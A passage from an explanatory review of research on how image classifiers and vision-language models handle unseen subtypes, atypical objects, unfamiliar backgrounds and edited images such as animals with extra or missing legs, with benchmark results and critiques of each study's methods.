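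Santurkar and colleagues also tested people to check that the seen and unseen subtypes belong together visually. Each person saw 20 pictures from each of two unnamed superclasses and then sorted 12 new pictures into the two groups. People did only slightly worse on unseen subtypes than on seen ones, and on Entity-30 and Living-17 the difference was within the margin of error. On the same two-way choice, the best network, DenseNet-121, did better than people on seen subtypes but worse on unseen ones.

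This comparison favours people, though. Leaving out the names stopped them from simply reading off the intended grouping, but most adults have seen Persian and Siamese cats before, and the network had not. The human results show that the task is possible for someone with ordinary experience of animals. They don't show how well a person would do after seeing only tiger cats and Egyptian cats. (The infants come closer to that condition, but they had seen only a dozen pictures.)

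### What the network had already learned

Santurkar and colleagues retrained only the network's last layer, which weighs the features computed by earlier layers, using labelled pictures of the subtypes the network had not seen (last column of the table). On Living-17 this raised accuracy from 58.2% to 86.0%. The network therefore already computed most of the features needed to group a Persian with a Siamese and separate both from foxes, but its original last layer weighted them wrongly.

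This fits the lion example, in which the network had both "face" and "size" and one labelled lion determined which one counted. But retraining left some of the loss. Networks that had all their layers trained on the previously unseen subtypes did better still, so the features were also partly responsible. The retrained scores are also slightly inflated, because the researchers picked the learning rate that gave the best test accuracy. After retraining, the subtypes are no longer unseen, so the last column measures how useful the features are and doesn't predict how a network will classify a breed that was not in its training data.

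They also tried four existing training methods for making networks less sensitive to altered pictures:

- *Erase noise* covers a random block of each training picture. It helped slightly. With ResNet-18, a smaller network, accuracy on the unseen subtypes of Living-17 went from 58.2% to 59.6%, a difference well within the margin of error.
- *Adversarial training* uses pictures with small changes chosen to cause mistakes. Networks trained this way often kept a slightly larger share of their accuracy on unseen subtypes, but their accuracy on seen ones usually fell. The benefit was clearer after retraining the last layer. For ResNet-50 on Non-living-26, accuracy then rose to 78.8%, compared with 76.6% after ordinary training.
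- *Gaussian noise* adds random speckle. It lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on unseen animals to 46.2%.
- *Stylised training* repaints the pictures so that texture becomes a poor guide and shape a better one. It lowered the same score to 44.0%.

The last result is a little surprising, since relying on texture is often considered a shortcut. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that texture may be an important feature for these tasks. That is plausible for animals, because an unfamiliar cat usually has fur, although texture would not help a network recognize a hairless one. At best, the methods raised the share of its accuracy that a network kept on unseen subtypes by a few percentage points. In the 2021 conference version of the paper, Santurkar and colleagues add that such methods help much more with corrupted pictures, and conclude that unseen subtypes may need different tools.

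One later approach uses a generative classifier, which learns to model what the pictures for each label look like and picks the label whose model best accounts for a new picture. An ordinary classifier learns only to separate the labels, so it can ignore any feature it does not need for that. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) compares generative classifiers trained from scratch with the networks in the original BREEDS study. At the same accuracy on seen subtypes, the generative classifiers were more accurate on unseen ones, and their advantage was much larger on Entity-30 than on Living-17. So at least part of the drop in the table comes from the training method.

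The scores in the table are now mainly of historical interest, because all the networks were 2010s designs and each was trained only on the training half of its task. The tasks are still in use. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) uses Living-17 and Non-living-26 to check whether a model's confidence remains reliable on unseen subtypes, and adds two larger tests. One covers 25 broad categories, with 383 seen subtypes and 3,872 unseen ones. The other holds out whole species from a known biological order, so biological classification shows how distant each unseen species is without relying on any model's measure of similarity.

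### Removing zebras from the captions

Many current models combine a vision network with a language model, so an experimenter can remove a category from more than one place. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) removed certain categories only from the data that connects the two parts. Their vision network had learned to classify ImageNet pictures, including pictures of zebras, and their language model could answer questions about zebras. They then used pictures paired with text to train an adapter, which converts the vision network's output into a form the language model can use. None of those pairs was supposed to involve zebras.

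In the small version of the experiment, the researchers removed zebras, bananas, pizzas, umbrellas and toothbrushes from the training data. They deleted every pair whose text named one of these or whose picture seemed to show one according to CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with descriptions. For the larger version, they added ten more things, such as flamingos and violins, and trained three models with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), each without five of the fifteen. The filtering removed at most 9% of the data. They then showed the trained models about 100 pictures of each thing.

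| Model | Detection with all pairs | Detection with the pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| Small model that matches text to pictures | 81.0% | 3.8% |
| Small model that writes descriptions | 84.0% | 1.2% |
| 7-billion-parameter model that writes descriptions | 87.3% | 21.5% |

The large model described one zebra as a giraffe and another as a "black and white striped giraffe". Information about the stripes had evidently reached the language model. It easily identified a horse-like animal with black and white stripes from a text description, but did not produce the word "zebra" for the picture.

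The scoring somewhat exaggerates the failure, because a description counted as a detection only if it contained the object's name. The model described one pizza as a large round pie with a crust and a filling, which is roughly right but counted as a miss. But it also described umbrellas as kites and bananas as peeled oranges, so the scoring can't explain the whole drop. The test is also harder than the one in BREEDS, where a network had to give a new breed a label it already used for other breeds. In this test, the model had to connect a familiar kind of picture with a familiar word when no training pair had connected them.

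Gideoni and colleagues' explanation is that pictures and words have different similarity structures. Write v for the vector (list of numbers) by which the vision network represents a thing and w for the vector that stands for the same thing in the language model. Suppose that v(zebra) = v(horse) + v(stripes). The simplest kind of adapter is a linear map T, for which

T(v(zebra)) = T(v(horse)) + T(v(stripes)).

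If T has learned to map horses and stripes correctly, it will map a zebra picture to w(horse) + w(stripes). This is correct only if w(zebra) = w(horse) + w(stripes) also holds in the language model. Gideoni and colleagues proved more generally that a linear map sending every v to its matching w exists if and only if every relation of this kind among the picture vectors also holds among the word vectors.

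They tested this with analogies such as king is to queen as man is to woman, which holds in a model if queen − king + man gives a vector close to the one for woman. They collected 15,455 analogies among 746 concepts, with several photographs for most concepts, and checked whether the correct fourth term was among the ten nearest to the computed vector. Every text model succeeded on more than 75% of the analogies, apparently including the text half of CLIP, and every vision model succeeded on less than 45%. Since many analogies hold among the words but not among the pictures, no linear map can match the two sets of vectors exactly.

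Gideoni and colleagues also compared similarities directly. Two captions about a small bird on a branch had a similarity of 0.97, where 1 means identical, but the photographs they described had a similarity of −0.06. Across a large set of captioned photographs, the typical mismatch between a vision model and a text model was about three times that between two models of the same kind. They attribute this to photographs and captions containing different information, so they expect it to persist in larger models. They present it as evidence against a strong version of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, but accept that weaker versions probably hold.

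The analogy test is weak evidence about zebras. Many of the analogies involve countries, cities or abstract words like "unreasonable", which are hard to show in a photograph, and Gideoni and colleagues say this probably explains the vision models' low scores. A vision model could fail on analogies about Paris and France and still preserve the relation between horses and zebras. A second experiment is more relevant. The researchers trained 37 models that differed only in their vision networks. Models whose vision and language parts agreed more closely tended to do better on four tests of common visual failures, including one that asks for the number of legs on a three-legged chicken. The relationship was close to zero on two tests of visual reasoning. These results are correlational, and the researchers say they have not yet shown that improving the agreement reduces the failures.

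Their other caveat is that some of the large model's 21.5% accuracy may come from pictures that slipped through the filter, though part may be a real benefit of size. The first filter missed the spelling "tooth brush" and left in about 20 pairs, which were enough for the model to detect toothbrushes much more often. With a stricter picture filter, accuracy fell by about half. They ruled out that the model was guessing likely objects from the scene, such as a toothbrush in any bathroom, because accuracy was still 19.6% when they asked it to name only the main object.

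### Learning that a crow is a bird

A model can do much better when the missing word is a broader label for things it can already name. Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, trained adapters on questions such as "Is there a crow in this image?" for 1,216 narrow categories, leaving out some or all of the questions about 53 broader categories, such as "bird" and "vegetable". They kept the vision network and the language model fixed, and the vision network had never received text, not even class labels. Any link between crows and birds therefore had to come from the language model.

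The models could then often correctly classify new pictures by whether they contained a bird, even when the adapter's training had included no questions about any broader category. Xu and colleagues scored the answers with macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives "yes" and "no" equal weight. With an 8-billion-parameter language model, the score was 78.4 out of 100, compared with 39.2 for always giving the more common answer. When the researchers replaced smaller language models with untrained copies, performance on the broader categories fell close to chance.

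The models might extend a category by applying a rule that if a picture shows a crow, it shows a bird. To test this, Xu and colleagues scrambled the training labels. One version paired "crow" with pictures of kayaks and "cardinal" with pictures of hummus, so the things called birds no longer looked alike. The models still learned the narrow labels, but their score for broader categories fell to 50.0, about chance. Another version swapped labels only within a category, so that "crow" might go with pictures of penguins, and the score was 79.8, as good as with correct labels. So the language model's knowledge that crows are birds was not enough by itself, and the pictures of birds also had to resemble one another.

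A comparison across the 53 categories supports the same conclusion. The models did better on categories whose members look more alike, while the language model's score on text-only questions about a category made no detectable difference. A model that depends on visual resemblance should find it harder to apply "bird" to a penguin than to a crow, because a penguin looks less like other birds, though the study did not test atypical members directly. The models were small by current standards and answered only yes-or-no questions in English, so larger systems with more varied training may behave differently.

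The results of Xu and Gideoni are compatible. Xu's adapter had learned to connect crow pictures with the word "crow", which gave the language model something close to "bird", whereas Gideoni's adapter had never connected a zebra picture with any suitable word. This suggests that a vision-language model will handle an unusual subtype fairly well if its training data names that subtype, even if no caption names the broader category. For example, a model will probably recognize a sphynx, a breed of hairless cat, as a cat if enough captions say "sphynx".

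### Web-scale training leaves few subtypes unseen

All these experiments depend on control over the training data, which is hard to keep as models grow. Gideoni and colleagues avoided the CLIP vision network that their 7-billion-parameter model normally uses, because it had already learned from pictures with text. *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction* (2024) reports experiments in which CLIP was trained further on some Entity-30 subtypes and then tested on others. But OpenAI had trained CLIP on pictures and captions from across the web, so it had almost certainly already seen geese, toasters and acoustic guitars, which are in the "unseen" half of Entity-30. A high score there shows that the further training did not damage what CLIP had learned, but is little evidence of how CLIP would treat a subtype that was new to it.

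To hold out Siamese cats from a web-scale model, its developers would have to find and remove every picture of one among hundreds of millions or more, including those captioned only "my pet", and then retrain the model. The 20 stray toothbrush pairs show that even a few missed examples can spoil such an experiment. Whether the model generalised or had seen thousands of Siamese cats hardly matters to someone who only wants to know if it will recognise one. The difference matters for cases that are rare even on the web, or that did not exist when the developers collected the data.

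Holding out a subtype is also an imperfect way to study atypical members. BREEDS assigns subtypes to the test half at random, so many of the unseen ones are typical, such as Siamese cats. The background can also change with the animal. In Living-17, networks learn "bear" from sloth bears and American black bears and are tested on brown bears and polar bears. A network that fails on a polar bear may be reacting to the white fur or to the snow.

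## Tests on real photographs of unusual members and settings

### Atypical objects

Saleh, Elgammal and Feldman (2016), in *The Role of Typicality in Object Classification*, tested networks on objects that look odd. Their photographs showed strange aeroplanes, boats, cars, chairs, motorbikes and sofas that people can still name correctly. (This Feldman is a cognitive scientist, not the Feldman who studied memorisation.)

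The test covered five networks trained on ImageNet. Because a network can lose accuracy on any new collection of pictures, the test also included 8,570 typical-looking photographs that were not in the training data. The networks mislabelled 31–39% of ImageNet's own test pictures, 44–52% of the new typical ones and 75–78% of the atypical ones. The accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network by Krizhevsky and colleagues, fell by about 11 percentage points on the new typical pictures and by another 25 on the atypical ones. VGG-19, a later and deeper network, made fewer errors than AlexNet on ImageNet's test pictures and the new typical ones, but slightly more on the atypical ones. The correct label was among the networks' top five guesses for a little over half of the atypical pictures.

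Saleh and colleagues then asked whether training could take typicality into account. They trained AlexNet further on 16,153 ImageNet pictures of the six categories and multiplied each picture's loss by a weight. To set the weights, a separate program learned what typical pictures look like and scored how well each training picture fitted. One rule gave extra weight to both extremes:

weight = α(T − μ)^d + β,

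where T is the picture's typicality score, μ is the average score, d is an even number, and α and β are constants. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after ten passes through the training pictures.

| Weighting | Atypical test pictures | Typical test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2 | 83.5 |
| Random | 66.5 | 83.8 |
| More weight on typical pictures | 68.6 | 79.9 |
| More weight on atypical pictures | 70.7 | 84.1 |
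| More weight on both extremes (d = 4) | 71.5 | 83.5 |

Even the unweighted network did far better than the original AlexNet, probably in large part because it chose among six labels instead of 1,000. Giving extra weight to both the most typical and the most atypical training pictures raised accuracy on atypical pictures by about six points without lowering it on typical ones. With a different training set of 4,950 photographs, the same rule raised accuracy by eight points on both. But favouring typical pictures and favouring atypical ones both helped on the atypical test, so the experiment only weakly supports any particular theory of how typicality should guide learning. The best result is probably slightly inflated because it is the highest of 13 weightings. Accuracy was still 12 points lower on atypical pictures than on typical ones.

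### Ordinary animals and objects in new places

Recognising a typical cow in an unusual setting, such as a beach, is a different problem from recognising an atypical cow. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) illustrates the first problem with three photographs labelled by a commercial service. The service labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but no animal, and for another seaside photograph its closest label was "mammal".

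Because three photographs are weak evidence, Beery and colleagues built a controlled test from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take pictures when they detect heat or movement. A camera trap's background barely changes, and no photographer chooses the framing. They used 57,868 pictures from 20 places in one region of the American Southwest, so that the species stayed the same. They trained the network on pictures taken at ten of the places on even-numbered days, then tested it on pictures taken at those ten places on odd-numbered days and on pictures from nine places it had not seen.

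| Input | Error at familiar places | Error at new places |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Cropping removes most of the background, and it cut the gap between familiar and new places from about 22 points to 11. The error rate still more than doubled at new places, so the background was only part of the problem. A cropped picture still shows the lighting and camera angle of its location, and a little scenery around the animal. The mix of species was similar in both groups of places, so Beery and colleagues think it probably doesn't explain the difference.

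Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, applied similar control to household objects. They paid people to photograph objects in their homes, following randomly chosen instructions about how to turn each object, where to put it and where to stand. The 50,000 pictures include chairs lying on their sides and teapots seen from above. The objects are mostly centred and unobstructed, which makes the pictures easier than ImageNet's in one respect. Of the 313 kinds of object, 113 are also ImageNet classes. On those, the performance of leading networks from 2012 to 2018 dropped by 40–45% compared with ImageNet. Newer networks did better on both sets, but the gap stayed large. The chairs themselves were ordinary, so the result concerns settings, viewpoints and poses, and does not show how networks treat strange chairs.

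### Photographs chosen because a network failed

The most extreme scores come from ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unedited photographs that Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, chose for their difficulty. They downloaded many pictures for each of 200 ImageNet classes and ran them through two versions of ResNet-50, the standard classifier in the earlier experiments. They deleted a picture if either version labelled any of ten crops of it correctly, or gave the correct label more than 15% confidence. They then picked clear pictures by hand from the rest.

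A freshly trained ResNet-50 got 2.2% of these pictures right, while ordinary networks get about 90% or more right on normal pictures of the same classes. The researchers estimate that people get about 90% of the hard pictures right, though the people tested were graduate students who had memorised the list of classes. Networks with different designs also did badly, so the pictures expose weaknesses that many networks share. For example, networks labelled a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx or a fox squirrel, and associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. Training a network on 80% of the set did not help with the other 20%, which suggests the pictures are hard for many unrelated reasons.

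ResNet-50's low score applies to photographs selected for their difficulty, not to photographs from outside ImageNet in general. Hendrycks and colleagues began with 81,413 photographs of dragonflies, and the filter deleted the roughly 89% on which ResNet-50 had at least some success, leaving 8,925. Further filtering and hand selection left 80, or about one in a thousand of the original photographs. ImageNet-A shows that networks fail badly on some clear pictures, but it does not measure how common such pictures are.

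Filtering also complicates comparisons between networks. In the final version of the paper, the best network trained only on ImageNet scored 28.2%, while training ResNet-50 on about ten times as much labelled data raised its score only to 11.4%. Some of the newer designs' advantage may come from making different mistakes than ResNet-50 does, because the researchers did not remove pictures that the newer designs classified correctly.

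### Whether CLIP relies on backgrounds

OpenAI's CLIP, trained on captioned web images rather than ImageNet's labels, performed far better than ImageNet networks on tests of this kind. OpenAI's original paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), reports that adapting CLIP to ImageNet shrank this advantage. A version trained on 16 labelled examples of each class matched the unadapted CLIP on ordinary ImageNet pictures but was less robust on the shifted ones. Learning ImageNet's labels apparently also taught CLIP some cues that work only on ImageNet.

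CLIP may have done well on these tests because it had already seen similar pictures. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) examined this possibility with CLIP models trained on a public collection of 200 million captioned images. The researchers removed the training images most similar to each of six test sets, until the remaining ones were no closer to the test pictures than ImageNet's training pictures are. CLIP lost at most 11% of its accuracy, on a set of sketches, so near copies explain only a little of its success. However, the remaining images still show far more kinds of scene than ImageNet does, so we cannot tell from this test how CLIP would treat a setting that was truly new to it.

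For many models, nobody outside the company can check whether the training data included the test photographs or similar ones, because the data is secret. Barbu and colleagues put a thin red border around every ObjectNet picture so that people can find copies in other collections. This works only for collections that people can search, and it doesn't detect other photographs of upturned chairs.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, objected that researchers had designed the older tests around the shortcuts of ImageNet networks, and that CLIP might have shortcuts of its own. They collected photographs of animals from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They ran a small CLIP model on the photographs and kept the 45 kinds of animal for which its accuracy clearly depended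 on the background. For each animal, they paired the backgrounds on which the model did best and worst. The small model recognised 98% of polar bears on snow but 71% on grass, and 88% of vultures in the sky but 42% in trees.

The resulting test is called CounterAnimal. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models Wang and colleagues tested on it.

| Model | Training data | Easy background | Hard background | Drop |
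|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CLIP that selected the photographs | 400 million web images | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
| Large CLIP | OpenAI's private collection | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 |
| Large CLIP | 2 billion web images | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 |
| Large CLIP | 1 billion carefully filtered web images | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4 | 66.1 | 15.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L, a newer and larger network | ImageNet | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 |

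Every CLIP model did worse on the hard backgrounds, including those not used to choose the photographs. Larger models and models trained on filtered data generally lost less accuracy, but training on more unfiltered data did not reliably help. The first row exaggerates the problem, as ImageNet-A does, because the researchers kept the photographs that were hard for that model, so the other rows are a better guide to CLIP in general.

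Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet networks are more robust to these particular backgrounds than CLIP is, but the difference looks modest in their own figures. ResNet-50 and the large CLIP model trained on 2 billion images scored almost the same as each other on both halves of the test. Other pairs with similar scores on the easy half differed by up to about seven points on the hard half, usually in favour of the ImageNet network. The test also disadvantages CLIP, because the photographs were selected for being hard for a CLIP model.

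It is also unclear how much of the drop comes from the background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tests this by cutting out each animal and putting it on plain grey, which should remove the drop if backgrounds caused all of it. For a large CLIP model, the drop fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points, so less than half of it came from the background. For a variant of CLIP that is given the animal's location but still receives the background, the drop shrank only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. The hard photographs seem to be harder for other reasons too. A flamingo photographed against the sky, for example, is probably flying and looks quite unlike one standing in water. *SwordBench* (2026), which reuses the photographs, presents the drop as a sign that CLIP relies partly on backgrounds, which fits these results.

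Wang and colleagues also tested two early vision-language models that answer in text. LLaVA-1.5, given 20 labels to choose from, scored 40.1% on the easy backgrounds and 30.1% on the hard ones. Its smaller drop is not evidence of robustness, because its score was already low on the easy backgrounds. Low scores can also depend heavily on how the tester poses the question, as Kisel and colleagues found with a later LLaVA model.

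### Whether better models are also better on unusual pictures

On ObjectNet and CounterAnimal alike, the models with the best ordinary scores also tended to do best on the difficult pictures. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line", because a chart with one point per model, ordinary accuracy along one axis and accuracy on the shifted pictures along the other, shows points close to a rising line. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, use a definition by Miller and colleagues from 2021. The pattern holds if, for every model,

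|Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) − a × Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy)| ≤ ε,

where ε is small and a is the same for all models. The function Φ⁻¹ stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2. If a = 2 and ε = 0, a model with 98% ordinary accuracy gets 84% on the shifted pictures, and one with 84% gets 69%. Better models do better on both, yet all of them lose accuracy.

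Salaudeen and colleagues argue that averaging hides harmful shortcuts, although people have often taken this pattern as evidence that such shortcuts are rare. The usual reasoning is that a model that relies heavily on a shortcut should gain accuracy on ordinary pictures and lose it on shifted ones, which would make the line slope downwards. But suppose a test set has 70 pictures that resemble the training data and 30 that do not. Model A gets 63 of the 70 and 6 of the 30 right, for a total of 69%. Model B gets 49 and 12, for 61%. Model A looks more robust, even though Model B is right twice as often on the unfamiliar pictures.

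Their method, OODSelect, searches for groups like those 30 pictures without knowing in advance what they have in common. The researchers train hundreds or thousands of different models on the same data and record which models label which shifted pictures correctly. They then look for a subset of a chosen size S on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with ordinary accuracy. Trying every subset would take far too long, so they give each picture a weight between 0 and 1 and adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimise

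correlation + λ(S − sum of the weights)².

The λ term penalises subsets of the wrong size.

One of their tests uses the camera-trap pictures of Beery and colleagues, with three locations for training and a fourth for testing. Models' accuracy at the familiar locations had a correlation of 0.89 with their accuracy on all the pictures from the fourth. On a subset of 1,000 of those pictures, the correlation was −0.77, so models that did better at the familiar locations generally did worse on the subset. The subset included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the pictures left out, such as those of centred bobcats in daylight, were more like the training data.

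The table shows the largest subsets with a clearly negative correlation, which the researchers define as −0.3 or lower.

| Test | All shifted examples | Largest such subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments about other groups of people | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue slides from another hospital (larger of two results) | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
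| Photographs of five kinds of thing from another collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camera-trap pictures from another location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches, after training on photographs, paintings and cartoons | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

Such a subset covers more than half of the examples only in the chest X-rays. For everyday photographs and wildlife, it covers between a quarter and a third, which is still enough to matter.

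A search through thousands of pictures could find some that, by chance, weak models got right and strong models got wrong. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues chose the pictures using 60% of the models, tuned the search with another 20%, and reported the correlation for the remaining 20%. The negative correlations recurred in this last group, where a coincidence would not be expected to recur. In the chest X-ray test they persisted, though more weakly, when the final models had entirely different designs. Random subsets of the pictures kept the usual positive correlation. The chosen subsets of different sizes also shared more pictures than chance would produce.

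These checks make a pure accident unlikely, but they do not show that a shortcut is responsible. Mislabelled pictures can have the same effect, because a better model is more likely to give the true answer and so be marked wrong. The researchers reply that general difficulty and random label errors are not the explanation, because the correlation was near zero on the pictures that models most often got wrong. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because if every model fails on a set of pictures, they all score the same, and the correlation is zero whatever the cause.

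The evidence that the subsets are coherent is also mixed. In the chest X-rays, one group of lung-lining conditions appeared in 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set, a real but small difference. For photographs, the researchers had AI models describe what set the chosen pictures apart. The answers for the camera traps included frost, motion blur and glare, which is plausible, but the researchers say the method gave inconsistent results. They also held back models for testing but not pictures, so it is unknown whether new pictures of the same kind would show the same reversal.

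Vision-language models not trained for these tasks mostly did not show the reversed pattern. On the subset of camera-trap pictures, for example, the correlation was 0.84. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because the ordinary and shifted pictures may both have been new to the models, or both in their training data. The result still suggests that the reversed pattern depends on what a particular training set teaches and is not a fixed property of the pictures.

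### Newer models on wildlife

ImageNet accuracy also only partly predicts how well today's vision networks do on scientific images. *BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) compared 46 networks on nine ecological tasks, including naming species in camera-trap pictures and dried plant specimens, identifying individual beluga whales, and recognising animal behaviour in drone video. Stevens kept each network fixed and trained only a simple classifier on its output. Differences in ImageNet accuracy accounted for 34% of the variation in average ecological score.

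The rank correlation between ImageNet and ecology scores was 0.55 for all 46 networks and 0.42 for those above 75% on ImageNet. Stevens estimates that, when two networks in that top group are compared, the one with the higher ImageNet score is worse for ecology about 30% of the time. On three individual tasks, the correlation in the top group fell below 0.25. DINOv2 and AIMv2, two general-purpose networks, both scored 86.7% on ImageNet, but their ecology averages were 41.7 and 36.9. BioCLIP 2, which specialises in living things, matched DINOv2 on ecology but scored only 80.0% on ImageNet.

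Stevens's conclusion that ImageNet accuracy stops predicting ecological performance once networks pass 75% is too strong for the nine tasks together. The 95% confidence interval for the top group's correlation runs from 0.15 to 0.65, which includes the correlation for all the networks. Correlations also tend to fall when one compares only high scorers, because the differences between them are small. The results do support testing good networks on wildlife pictures before choosing one for wildlife work.

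They also show that camera traps are still difficult. On a scale of 0 to 100 that counts rare species as much as common ones, the original CLIP scored 23.2 on camera-trap pictures. SigLIP 2, a 2025 successor to CLIP, scored 29.3, and DINOv2 scored 30.5, the best of the networks Stevens lists. Training a whole network for the task would raise these scores, which are not comparable with the error rates Beery and colleagues reported. The networks are far smaller than the leading commercial models of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what those models can do. Researchers are still working on transfer between places, now over longer distances. *WildIng* (2026), for example, uses camera-trap pictures from the African savanna as well as the American Southwest.

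Better models and more varied training data have reduced the failures on unusual settings. But a natural photograph can be unusual in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which failures remain. Editing a picture can separate these influences. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) describes a test that places objects from 33 ImageNet classes, such as African elephants and park benches, on the same set of artificial backgrounds, so an elephant in snow can be compared directly with an elephant in a desert.

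## Edited images: recognising the object but assuming its usual features

Editing can also change the animal but not the background, for example by giving a dog a fifth leg. A vision-language model that labels such a dog correctly may still report the usual four legs.

Researchers measure this error with pairs of images: an original showing an object as it usually is, and an edited version (papers call it a counterfactual image) that changes one feature, such as the number of legs or the colour. Breed, pose, lighting and background stay the same, so they can't explain a difference between the two scores. A model that always answered from general knowledge would get every original right and every edited image wrong, while a model that counted well would do equally well on both. If a model gives the usual number for an edited image, the likely cause is its prior (the answer it would give without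 the image) rather than careless counting.

### Birds with three legs

Early tests of this kind mostly asked yes-or-no questions, many of which stated the usual belief. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang et al., 2025) introduced VLMBias, the first large test to ask neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" An image generator drew 91 animals and added a leg to each, producing 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. The researchers checked every picture by hand. They also altered logos, flags, chess sets and game boards, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo.

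Five leading models of early 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered every question about a sample of unedited pictures correctly. Their average accuracy on the edited pictures was 17.05%, with 1.01% for the birds and 2.50% for the mammals. Of all answers about the animals, 94% were the usual number of legs. The table shows the percentage of correct answers by task, with OpenAI's later GPT-5 for comparison.

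| What the model had to judge | Average of five models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Animal legs | 2.1 | 4.8 |
| Parts of logos | 6.1 | 15.0 |
| Stars and stripes on flags | 9.3 | 25.8 |
| Chess pieces | 26.3 | 84.7 |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.3 | 18.2 |
| Optical illusions | 50.9 | 48.5 |
| One odd cell in a patterned grid | 22.4 | 18.2 |

The overall average slightly overstates how well the five models did because it includes the illusion questions. These have only two possible answers, so guessing gives 50%, and half of the pictures were unaltered. Without these questions, the average is about 11%. GPT-5 reached 30.72% overall, but much of its gain came from the chess pieces, and it still miscounted the legs of nearly every animal.

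The extra legs are fairly easy to see. Vo and colleagues showed the animals to 78 people, who judged about half of the edited pictures correctly when they had a fifth of a second to look and about 94% when they had two seconds. Moondream, a 2-billion-parameter model whose developers trained it to point at each thing it counts, got 74% of the animals right, compared with 9.5% for the best of the five large models.

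### Fewer and extra parts

VLMBias only ever added legs to animals, and some of its other tasks involve large numbers, such as the 19 lines of a Go board, that a model might miscount anyway. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) introduced a broader test that mostly uses small numbers. Its 554 pairs of images cover 379 subjects, including a parrot with four legs, a gecko with one and a cottage with three chimneys. For each image, the model chose among four numbers, which always included the true count and, for edited images, the usual count.

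Across 16 models, average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the original images to 49.5% on the edited ones, while human accuracy fell from 98.9% to 97.5%. The human figures come from majority votes among 25 people who each saw the picture for a few seconds. Individuals probably made more mistakes, but the votes show that the pictures are clear.

On edited images, 77% of the models' errors matched the usual count. That count was one of three wrong options, so random errors would have matched it about a third of the time. When models had to supply the number themselves, accuracy was 46.8% and about 74% of the errors still matched the usual count, so the four options didn't cause the pattern.

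Weak counting also caused some of the errors. Accuracy on edited images fell from 69% when there were two of the part in question to 20% when there were seven or more. The originals showed no such decline, presumably because a model that has learned that spiders have eight legs can answer without counting them. High scores on ordinary pictures can therefore hide poor counting as well as reliance on the prior.

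Models did much worse when the edit removed something. They gave the usual count for 64–67% of images with a missing part, such as a three-legged dog, but for 22–36% of images with an added one. The errors on missing parts are more worrying because real animals lose legs and tails far more often than they gain them. Accuracy was also much lower for insects and other crawling creatures (20%) than for houses (82%). Models probably have a much weaker prior about houses, because real houses vary in their number of chimneys while insects hardly vary in their number of legs.

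Anthropic's Sonnet 5 scored highest on the original images, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the edited images right. Both it and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored lower on the edited images than the best open models (those anyone can download), Gemma-4-31B at 64.6% and Qwen3.8-27B at 62.1%. Alzahrani and colleagues had switched off step-by-step reasoning and limited answer length, so these scores may understate what the two commercial models can do.

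Larger models did better in most of the open families but worse in Gemma-3. Vo and colleagues had found that in two older families, the larger models gave the usual answer more often. Size evidently has no consistent effect. A bigger model may be better at counting but also more biased towards the usual answer.

The researchers tried four ways of making models rely more on the picture. None closed more than a small part of the gap.

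| Change | Models tested | Gain on edited images (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring everything except the parts to count | 16 | 4.3 |
| A hint that some images are altered and that only visible parts count | 16 | 4.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 4 | 3.8 |
| Amplifying the model's internal attention to the parts to count | 14 | 3.3 |

Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the word does not trigger the usual answer. The model recognises the parrot in the picture, and the gain from blurring the rest of the bird fits that explanation.

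### How the prior wins

A model could miss a fifth leg because its vision network doesn't detect it, or because the information is lost before the model answers. Vo and colleagues tested this with a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's internal activity. Using only the output of the vision network in a small version of LLaVA-OneVision, the probe distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95% accuracy. The full model was right half the time, because it answered "four" for 99% of the pictures. The probe was trained on thousands of similarly generated pictures, so it may have detected traces of the editing as well as the legs. Even so, the language model receives information that distinguishes the pictures and does not use it.

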